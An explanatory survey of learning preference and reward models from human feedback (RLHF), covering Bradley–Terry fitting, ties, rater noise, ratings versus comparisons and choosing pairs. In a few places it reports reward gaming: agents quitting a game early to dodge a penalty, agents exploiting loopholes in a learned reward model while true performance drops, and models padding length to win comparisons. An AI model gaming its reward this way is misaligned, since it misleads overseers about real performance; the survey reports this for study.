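# Learning preference models from human feedback in language, games and planning

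## What a preference model is and what it is used for

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options a person would prefer. Researchers fit it to people's judgements, such as that one summary of an article is better than another, that one backgammon move is better than the alternatives, or that one itinerary suits a trip better. The fitted model can then predict those people's preferences between options that nobody has judged yet, and researchers can use its predictions to train another system or to choose among that system's outputs. Companies that build chat assistants use preference models to shape how the assistants answer. The method is older than these assistants, and researchers have also applied it to board games, video games, simulated robots and plans.

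Preference models are useful because people can often recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for it. This matters most in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. Someone must supply a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. For chess, the designer can give one point for a win. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder case of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and nobody knows exactly which function. A rough guess can produce bad behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early because quitting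 avoided a penalty.

The same difficulty arises wherever quality is a matter of judgement. Researchers have long graded machine-written summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which ROUGE tracked human judgement poorly. Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, observed that backgammon experts can pick the best move but do not think in absolute scores. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that most users of the travel company Trip.com's planning service type a minimal or free-form request, whereas earlier tests of planning software assumed a checklist of constraints.

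### The basic terms

A *rater* is a person who judges options. A *comparison* is a judgement that one of two options is better, that they are equal, or that the rater cannot compare them. A *rating* is a judgement of one option alone. A *reward model* is a preference model that gives each option a numerical score. The wider the gap between two scores, the more confidently the model predicts which option a rater will choose. Most preference models in use are reward models, because scores rank any number of options consistently and a reinforcement learning algorithm can use them directly as the reward.

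A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The term comes from games and robotics but also applies to text. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) treats a language model as a rule that takes a prompt and returns a probability for every possible response, which makes the model a policy. A *segment* is a short stretch of an agent's behaviour, usually a video clip.

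| Term | Language | Games | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Summary A conveys the post better than summary B | The agent drives better in the left clip | Itinerary A is better than itinerary B |
| Rating | 6 out of 7 for accuracy | "Wrong" for a single move | Four stars for one itinerary |
| Rater | A contractor who reads both summaries | A backgammon expert, or a contractor who watches clips | A travel expert |
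| Policy | The model's way of continuing a prompt | The rule that turns screen images into joystick movements | The rule that turns a request into an itinerary |
| Reward | One number for the finished summary | A number at each step of play | One number for the finished plan |
| Segment | A single paragraph, if raters judged it alone | One or two seconds of play | One day of a trip, if raters judged it alone |

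### The common loop

Most systems in this field go through the same cycle. The system produces options, people judge them, and researchers fit a model to the judgements. They then use the model's score to train the system or pick its output.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, used a reward model to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. They started with a model trained to imitate the summaries that users write of their own posts. For each post they collected the user's summary and others written by the current policy (the model being trained) and by earlier or simpler models. They paired these summaries and asked raters which one would better convey the post to someone who read only the summary. The public dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. They then fitted the reward model, a copy of the summarising model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.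 During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote a summary, the reward model scored it as a whole, and the learning algorithm shifted the policy towards summaries with higher scores. Raters could then compare the new policy's summaries, and the cycle could repeat.

In practice the steps overlap. Christiano and colleagues ran them all at once, so raters were always judging fairly recent behaviour. This helps because, during training, a policy's behaviour drifts away from the examples researchers used to fit the reward model, and the model's scores may be wrong for the new behaviour.

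A developer can also use the score to choose an output without changing the system that produces it. Tesauro's backgammon program played the legal move whose resulting position ranked best, and a developer can do the same with text by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Qu and colleagues used the same score as the reward in training and to compare planning methods, and they found that reinforcement learning gave consistent gains over the other methods. That result calls for some caution because the methods were judged by the same score that the training was designed to increase.

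### Why not learn from demonstrations?

An alternative is to show the system what to do. In *imitation learning*, the system copies recorded human actions; for a language model, this means training on answers that people wrote. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers infer a reward function that would explain the recorded actions, then train an agent with it. A preference model also provides a learned reward, but it is trained on people's judgments of examples they are shown rather than on their actions.

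Demonstrations require a person who can perform the task. Nobody can easily show a simulated robot with many joints and an inhuman body how to move, but almost anybody can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) points out that a rater only has to judge accurately. It describes an experiment by Warnell and co-authors in which people rated an agent as it learned a task, then tried the task themselves and did worse than the agent.

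Models trained by imitation also tend to do no better than the people they copy. The best evidence that training on human judgements can do better comes from work on summarising Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained on comparisons over the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated the users' summaries. Some of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger model trained on comparisons still won about 65% of the time after they corrected for this. The users had written their summaries quickly, however, and a professional editor's would have been harder to beat.

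One reason is that imitation treats all departures from the human text in much the same way. The usual training objective, as Stiennon and colleagues note, does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, but a rater does.

Another problem with inverse reinforcement learning is that several distinct rewards may explain the same expert behaviour, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good, so any expert behaviour is optimal. People are also not always trying to communicate when they act. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) remark in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that it is much easier to ask for coffee at eight every morning than to make it at eight for several days in the hope that a machine will learn to do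 it.

Demonstrations are still useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the language model GPT-3 into a general assistant. They first trained it on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts, then collected rankings of its outputs on about 33,000 prompts and fit a reward model. This order makes sense because a choice between two very poor answers teaches a model little. Demonstrations can also be treated as comparisons. Tesauro's data were an expert's recorded moves, and he assumed that the expert preferred each chosen move to every other legal one.

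### The reward modelling agenda of 2018

The argument for having people judge behaviour rather than demonstrate it assumes that judging is easier. Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, stated this assumption explicitly and built a research programme on it. They asked how to create agents that behave as their user intends, and proposed separating *what* the user wants, which a reward model learns, from *how* to achieve it, which is left to reinforcement learning.

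Separating the reward model from the learning algorithm lets researchers test the reward model by itself, before any agent has acted on it, and switch to a better learning algorithm without collecting people's judgments again. Users need to judge only a fraction of what the agent does. They also do not have to work out which of many moves won the match, because the learning algorithm does this.

The approach depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. The argument for this is by analogy. Nobody can define the visual difference between a cat and a dog, but a neural network can learn it from enough labelled pictures. The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an example from complexity theory. Finding a round trip through a network of points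 that visits each one exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

The second analogy overstates how reliable raters are, because a computer checks a round trip without error, whereas a person who reads an essay can miss a false claim. The agenda itself lists some exceptions. Judging a yes-or-no answer is about as hard as answering the question, unless the user can also ask for an explanation. People also cannot directly judge machine code, or the introduction of a gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear years later.

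For such cases, Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people to judge harder ones. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, reading every draft would soon exhaust a rater, so one assistant summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and another traces how the characters develop. Raters train each assistant in the ordinary way, since its job is narrower than writing the novel. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes shrink or accumulate along the chain.

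They describe several ways that even the simple version could go wrong. Feedback may cost too much. The reward model may fail in situations that no rater saw, and some mistakes, such as a robot injuring a bystander, are too serious to make even once. An agent may also do badly even when its reward is perfectly good. They suggest that the greatest weakness of the approach may be that the agent can find loopholes in the reward model, which raise its score while its real performance falls. They reproduce early results from Atari video games, where the learned reward followed the true game score closely in some games, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout.

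The agenda considers a single user with a single agent and sets aside the question of whose preferences the model should learn. Anyone who builds a real system has to answer it somehow. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their 40 contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### What people compare, and why it matters

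The loop is the same in every domain, but the options are not, and much of the difficulty lies in the options.

With text, raters usually compare two whole responses to the same prompt. Sharing a prompt makes the comparison fair, but a single judgment has to cover every sentence, good and bad. What counts as better also depends on the prompt, since a virtue in a short story may be a fault in a factual answer. In the data of Ouyang and colleagues, about 46% of prompts asked for open-ended writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas.

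In a board game, the options are the legal moves from one position, or the positions they lead to. A backgammon player has about 20 to choose from at a time. Wins and losses provide an outside check on the model. If it agrees with the expert and still loses, something is wrong with the model or the expert.

In video games and simulated robotics, an episode can be too long for people to watch in full, so Christiano and colleagues showed raters segments of one to two seconds. Raters took three to five seconds to answer each comparison. The drawback is that the two clips generally begin in different situations, so a rater might prefer one because the agent acted well in it or because the agent happened to start somewhere promising. Games also have a real score, which experimenters can hide from the agent and use afterwards to check what the reward model learned. They can also replace the person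 with a *simulated rater*, a program that answers each comparison from the known score.

Plans are usually judged as a whole, and a single flaw, such as an impossible train connection, can make an itinerary useless. Qu and colleagues therefore check a plan's format and common sense first, and only then score its softer qualities and its fit to the traveller's wishes. Human judgements are also scarcer for plans. Qu and colleagues calibrated their score against 1,468 comparisons by 203 travel experts, while the summarisation project had more than forty times as many comparisons. Travellers differ in what they want, such as whether to start late each morning, so a model of what experts prefer on average may still be wrong about the person who is going.

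### From backgammon to chat assistants

Tesauro trained his backgammon networks on expert move choices in the late 1980s. In 2011 two groups, Akrour and co-authors and Cheng and co-authors, independently introduced *preference-based reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns its goal from qualitative judgements such as comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern method to these two groups, while Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, finds older roots in economics, philosophy and optimal control. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks, using comparisons of short clips. OpenAI researchers then applied it to text, first for narrow tasks such as summaries and in 2022 for general instructions, with InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3. Raters preferred answers from the smallest version of InstructGPT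 to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed the same year, and the method became generally known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Early reward models scored one quality on one task, such as the usefulness of a summary, while *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* describes a growing number that score responses across many tasks. Some no longer depend on people for every judgement, and Yu and colleagues survey methods in which a language model supplies the comparisons.

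## How comparisons are turned into a numerical score

Turning raters' comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how scores lead to choices. Most researchers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the scores of A and B. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default way to train reward models on comparisons.

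### The Bradley–Terry model

Let *a* and *b* be the scores of A and B. Each time a rater compares A and B, A seems to be worth *a* plus some random error, B seems to be worth *b* plus another random error, and the rater picks whichever seems better. If *a* is larger, the rater usually picks A, but the errors sometimes reverse the order, more often when the scores are close.

How often it happens depends on the distribution of the errors. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that errors from a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, lead to a simple formula:

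P(A over B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the first response is preferred as the logistic function of the gap *a* − *b* between the two responses' scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Normally distributed errors lead to the older Thurstone model, whose curve has nearly the same shape. The Bradley–Terry formula is more popular partly because its derivative is simple, and training a neural network requires derivatives. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula from a more general model in which each response has a distribution of possible scores.

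The formula does not specify what is scored. For text, the score usually applies to the whole response. For video clips, Christiano and colleagues calculated each clip's score by summing the rewards their model predicted at each step.

Elo ratings in chess use the same formula. In *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, Coulom gives each competitor a positive strength, exp(score), and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, so one unit of score is worth about 174 Elo points.

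### Fitting the scores

Researchers fit the model by looking for the scores that make the raters' answers as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the *cross-entropy loss*, which for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's answer. If that probability was near 1, the loss is close to zero. If the model scored the rejected option 5 points higher than the chosen one, the loss is about 5.

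Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons. The total loss is −8 ln P − 2 ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance that A wins. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a total of 6.9, and a gap of 3 gives 6.5, most of it from the two comparisons that A lost. The minimum is 5.0, at P = 0.8, where the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. With only two options, the best gap is the logarithm of the observed odds.

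Now suppose that B beats C in 7 of 10 comparisons, which gives a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Nobody has compared A with C, but the two gaps add up to ln(28/3), or about 2.23, so the model predicts that A will beat C with probability 28/31, or about 90%. In Coulom's terms, the three strengths are in the ratio 28 : 7 : 3, and A leads C by 388 Elo points.

A neural reward model also learns scores from comparisons, but it computes each score from the text or the screen image. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss, and these changes also affect the scores of similar options that no rater has seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on differences in reward.

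The *Plackett–Luce model*, which Yu and colleagues describe, extends this model to rankings by assuming that the rater picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the strengths above, the ranking A, B, C has probability 28/38 × 7/10, or about 52%. Researchers can also break a ranking into pairs and use the ordinary loss.

If A beats B in all 10 comparisons, a larger gap between their scores always fits the data better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Coulom avoids this by adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss for each competitor, against an opponent with a score of 0. If A and B are the only competitors, A's ten wins then give a gap of about 2.8 and a predicted win rate of 94%. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) likewise pulls scores towards a neutral baseline, to keep the scores of undefeated or winless texts finite.

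### When no set of scores fits

Suppose that raters compare A with C, and A wins only 5 times out of 10. No three scores can fit all the results, because the first two require a gap of 2.23 between A and C and the new one requires a gap of zero. The scores with the lowest loss predict that A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 53% of the time and A beats C 67% of the time. Each prediction is about 17 percentage points away from the observed rate. If the raters kept answering in these proportions, collecting more comparisons would not help, because the error comes from the assumption of a single score.

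These preferences are not cyclic, because a cycle would need C to beat A more than half the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A beat C 60% of the time, the order A, B, C would be consistent, but the scores would still not fit. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, point out that the model requires the logarithms of the odds to add up, which is a stronger condition than a consistent order. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) similarly notes that preferences can contain a cyclic component and still be transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C).

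The fitted scores can also rank players in the wrong order. Bertrand and colleagues study a family of three-player games in which player 1 beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, and player 2 beats player 3 almost always. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent, and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. If every pair plays equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks players by their total wins. Player 2 has the most wins and ranks first, even though it loses to player 1 more often than it wins.

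Such patterns could arise when options differ in several qualities. Summary A may be obviously more accurate than B, and B obviously more complete than C. But if C is much easier to read than A, raters may split evenly between A and C. A single score implies a fixed trade-off between accuracy and readability, while a rater may weigh them differently depending on which difference stands out.

Combining several raters' preferences can also produce a cycle, even if each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which describes none of the raters. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves,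 under standard assumptions, that some reward model can capture a group's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle.

This matters more if cycles are common. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites studies that found them among Go programs and in games between human chess players. But contests may produce cycles for reasons that don't apply when people compare two summaries. For instance, one style of play may counter another.

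### Ties and careless answers

The basic formula does not allow for ties. Christiano and colleagues let raters say that two clips were equally good, and recorded a tie as half a preference for each clip. The loss for such a pair is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie moves the scores closer together. The researchers left out pairs that the rater could not compare.

Counting a tie as half a win and half a loss is easy, but it treats ten ties exactly like five wins and five losses. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares this method with two older models that treat a tie as a separate outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a rater declares a tie when the perceived difference is below some threshold. The chance that A wins is exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + ν exp(*b*)), where ν is at least 1 and a larger ν means more ties. In Davidson's model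 of 1970, as given in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are proportional to exp(*a*), exp(*b*) and ν exp((*a* + *b*)/2). In both models, ties become more likely as the scores get closer.

The way ties are handled can change the scores substantially. Suppose A beats B 8 times, loses twice and ties 10 times. Half-and-half coding gives a gap of 0.62 between their scores, Rao–Kupper gives 0.90 and Davidson gives 1.39. Davidson's gap is the same as it would be without the ties, because his model keeps the ratio of wins to losses equal to the ratio of the strengths. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that the Rao–Kupper model does not have this property. Half-and-half coding is probably good enough if ties are rare or if only the order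 of the options matters. An explicit tie model is better when ties are frequent and someone needs to predict them, as in public rankings of chatbots.

Careless answers are a different problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows, but people press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of the random answers favour each option, so the predicted probability becomes

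0.9 × P(A over B) + 0.05

and can never leave the range from 5% to 95%. One slip on an obvious pair now adds at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Without the correction, a slip on a pair with a gap of 10 would cost about 10, and training would shrink a gap that was in fact right.

In the worked example, the correction widens the gaps. If some of the losses are slips, the gap between A and B has to rise from ln 4 to ln 5 to explain 8 wins out of 10, and the gap between B and C rises from ln(7/3) to ln(13/5). The predicted rate at which A beats C hardly changes, at 89%. The 10% is assumed rather than measured and is the same for every rater, although researchers can also estimate each rater's reliability.

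### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the predictions. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero is, and researchers have to set it by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predicted rewards to have a mean of zero. The choice of zero is harmless when all the clips are equally long, but it matters when an agent can make an episode longer or shorter, because adding a constant to the reward at each step can then change which behavior earns the most total reward.

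With text, each prompt has a separate constant because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. A score also means little on its own. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) produced scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard set of test responses.

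The scale of the scores is also ambiguous. Many researchers multiply the gap between two scores by a *rationality coefficient*, which is high for a careful rater and low for an erratic one. Doubling the coefficient and halving all the scores gives identical predictions. An 80% win rate might therefore come from a careful rater with a mild preference or an erratic rater with a strong one, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that nobody can distinguish the two without a known reward to calibrate against. Researchers usually set the coefficient to 1, so the scores measure preference in units of the rater's own noise.

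A perfect rater would reveal less about the scores than a noisy one. A rater who always prefers A to B and B to C gives the same answers whether the scores are 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1, so only mistakes show that two options are close. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a version of this for agents that act over time. They show that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise also reveal the sizes of the gaps. They stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Real raters may not follow that form, and real datasets hold only a few judgements of each pair, so the gaps in a fitted model are less reliable than the order.

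Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, and they propose replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. A correct ranking is enough if a developer samples several answers and keeps the best, but it is not enough for choices that involve risk. For example, if one plan leads to A or C with equal chance and another leads to B for certain, the scores from the worked example make the first plan worth 1.12 on average and the second worth 0.85. If B's score were 2, the ranking would be the same, but the second plan would be better.

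### Ranking support vector machines

The *ranking support vector machine* does not use probabilities. The researcher describes each option by a list of features, such as the number of pieces on a board, and the score is a weighted sum of them. In every comparison, the winner's score should exceed the loser's by at least 1. A pair that meets this margin adds nothing to the total error, and any other pair adds the amount by which it falls short. The method finds weights that keep the total error low, with a penalty on large weights so that it does not meet the margins simply by scaling up every score.

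Unlike Bradley–Terry, the method stops adjusting scores for pairs that it already separates clearly, but it loses the information in how often an option wins. In the worked example, with the penalty on weights left out, the gap that minimises the loss is exactly 1 for both the pair that split 8 to 2 and the pair that split 7 to 3. The method suits problems with good hand-made features and fairly consistent judgements, where only the order matters. One chess study used it to learn from experts' annotations. It is a poor choice when raters often disagree and the size of the majority carries information.

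### Regression on ratings

If raters have scored each option separately, researchers can train the network to predict the rating itself, usually by minimising the squared error, without a model of choice. The network's scores can then be read on the raters' scale. Wang and colleagues trained such a model on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, so a developer could use it to discard every response scored below 3. A Bradley–Terry score does not allow this kind of cutoff, because it only supports choices between responses to the same prompt.

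Ratings are coarser than comparisons, however. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters who compared them directly still agreed on a winner in 45.5% of cases. Turning ratings into comparisons also worked poorly in the team's early experiments, perhaps because the conversion cannot recover those finer preferences.

Wang and colleagues ran what they describe as the first properly matched test of the two methods. They collected both ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and responses, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on each, and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses from which the model has to pick the better one. Regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss scored 91.5, and a version of that loss that used the strength of each preference scored 92.7. Training on ratings first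 and then on comparisons with their strengths scored 93.7.

These differences are small and come from one dataset and one base model, so they do not establish which approach is best. They suggest that having both kinds of data is useful. Wang and colleagues recommend regression for filtering training data and Bradley–Terry for reinforcement learning.

### Using the strength of a preference

Raters can often say that one response is "slightly better" or "much better", but the ordinary loss ignores this difference in strength. The test above included two ways of using these strength ratings. One subtracts a margin from the gap, so that a "much better" response has to win by more. The other multiplies the loss by the strength, so that a "much better" response with strength 3 counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. The multiplier scored 92.7, and the margin scored 91.5, no better than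 ignoring strength. Yu and colleagues describe another method, *soft labels*, which might record a slight preference as 0.7 of a win rather than a full win.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that margins and multipliers are improvised, since neither comes from a model of how raters choose between grades. They treat each grade as a range of score gaps, and learn the boundaries between ranges from the data along with the scores. A gap just above zero might fall in the range for "negligibly better", and a larger one in the range for "significantly better". The Rao–Kupper tie model works the same way, with "tie" as the middle range. Learning the boundaries is more principled than using margins or multipliers when raters use the grades consistently. If one rater's "better" means the same as another's "much better", shared boundaries will be wrong for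 both.

### Predicting the comparison directly

The remaining option is to give up the single score and use a *pair model*, which reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts which response the rater will prefer. It can represent any pattern of preferences, including cycles and the 80%, 70% and 50% in the worked example.

Pair models, which compare two responses at a time, have practical drawbacks. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 predictions, while a reward model needs only 100 scores. The prediction can also change when the two responses swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, report that shuffling the order during training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the best pair model scored 90.0, below every model that gave scores, and a pair model that wrote out its reasons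 first scored 88.1. Wang and colleagues still recommend pair models that write out their reasons when a person will make the final decision and can read them.

Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise that gives each response several numbers instead of one. In the simplest case, each response has two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the gap between responses 1 and 2 is *x*₁*y*₂ − *y*₁*x*₂. If every *y* is 1, the gap is *x*₁ − *x*₂, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If three responses sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next about 70% of the time, as in a noisy game of rock-paper-scissors. The model processes each response only once, so 100 responses again need 100 passes.

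This model predicted every comparison correctly on four datasets that Zhang and colleagues constructed to be cyclic, while Bradley–Terry models predicted 50% to 63% correctly. This shows that the model can represent cyclic preferences, but not that people have them. On RewardBench, it raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with a small base model, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 with a larger one. When Zhang and colleagues used it to train a chat model, the answers won more often against a reference model but also became longer. After they corrected for length, the Bradley–Terry versions were ahead in the final round in all four settings.

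Cyclic models are also harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no parametric model that allows cycles can have a concave log-likelihood. Without concavity, a search that keeps improving the fit is not guaranteed to reach the best one. Neural reward models lack that guarantee anyway, so this is mainly a drawback in small statistical studies. A more general difficulty is that a cycle has no best option, so a developer who finds a cycle must decide what to train towards. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) models the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences separately, which at least shows how much of the data a single score can explain.

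## How the question is put and which pairs are shown

Before fitting any scores, researchers have to decide what to ask raters and which options to show them. These decisions matter because a choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information. At three to five seconds per answer, the pace of the raters in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a person gives about 700 to 1,200 answers an hour, but many of them are predictable and so convey less than one bit. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimate that raters provide only a few hundred bits per hour.

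### Comparisons and ratings

The usual argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently. One rater's 3 may be another's 4, even if both would prefer the same option. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, using 150 Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, each judged 50 paintings on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on every quality and also compared pairs of paintings, with ties allowed. The paintings, experts and qualities were the same both times, so differences in agreement should come mostly from the format.

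| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among the five experts' rankings (Kendall's W, from 0 to 1) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between the rankings of two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Share of high, medium and low triplets in the right order | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Share of pairs that an expert's ranking orders as the whole panel's does | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Kendall's W was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

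However, each expert made 612 comparisons for each quality but gave only 50 ratings, so mistakes in the comparisons had many more chances to average out. Zhao and colleagues found that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal, which suggests that the format itself helps. The study is small, and experts who judge art by explicit criteria may not behave like contractors who judge chatbot answers. But the result fits an earlier machine translation study that Zhao and colleagues cite, in which Song and co-authors found that raters agreed more when they saw translations side by side than when they marked errors in one translation at a time.

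Ratings supply a fixed scale, which comparisons lack. Comparisons among landscapes cannot show whether the best landscape is better than an average figure painting, or whether all 50 landscapes are poor. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined ratings with comparisons. They fitted scores to the comparisons, but used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as anchors, pulling the scores of those paintings towards their average ratings. With the anchors, scores from two fitting methods differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without them. This shows that the anchors stabilise the scale, though two methods can agree and still share an error.

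Comparisons can also be easier for a model to learn from, even when the rater makes no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues replaced their simulated raters' comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip. On simulated robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. In Atari games, where each reward had already been reduced to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better.

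### Rankings, strengths and ties

A rater can also rank several options at once. Ranking four answers from best to worst settles six pairs and conveys up to 4.6 bits, since there are 24 possible orders. Picking only the best settles three pairs and conveys up to 2 bits. The rater has to read all four answers either way, so the full ranking often seems worth the extra effort. But the six pairs are not independent, because each answer appears in three of them. A rater who misreads one answer may get three pairs wrong.

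Asking how much better one option is also adds information, but it brings back the main problem with ratings, which is that different people use the same scale differently. Researchers can also ask for reasons. Basu, Singhal and Dragan, in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), added questions about features of a robot's behaviour to ordinary comparisons. In a laboratory study of driving style, people preferred the behaviour the robot learned this way and reported a better experience training it.

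Raters who see no difference between two options need a way to say so. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) let simulated raters answer "about equal", using a choice model equivalent to the Rao–Kupper tie model. With their settings, a rater facing two equally good options calls them equal 46% of the time. The extra answer reduced wrong choices and sped up learning. The test was favourable because the simulated raters followed exactly the choice model that the learning method assumed.

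Raters also need a separate "cannot tell" answer, which Christiano and colleagues provided. Without it, a confused rater will probably choose "equal", and the model will learn that two very different clips are worth the same.

### How much to show at once

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more informative per clip but much less informative per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip. For longer clips, rating time grew roughly in proportion to length.

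Shortening an already short clip removes information but saves the rater hardly any time, because most of that time goes to working out what is going on. Once clips are long enough that judging time grows in proportion to length, each extra second adds the same amount of rater time but less information than the one before. The researchers therefore aimed for the shortest clips in this range and settled on one to two seconds.

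On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results if they had shown people single frames instead of short clips. Whole episodes, on the other hand, take people longer to compare. Earlier work by Akrour and co-authors had asked people to compare entire trajectories, and Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

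The best clip length also depends on the task. In Atari games, longer clips were often easier to judge because they gave more context. With human raters, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing.

### Choosing the pairs

A thousand clips make almost half a million pairs, so raters can see only a tiny fraction of them. The simplest rule is to pick pairs at random. *Active* methods instead use earlier answers to look for the pair whose answer would be most informative.

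Christiano and colleagues chose which pairs to show using an *ensemble*, a set of models trained for the same task with some random variation. They trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed raters the ones on which the three predictions varied most. When the models all predict the same answer, asking a rater probably provides less information.

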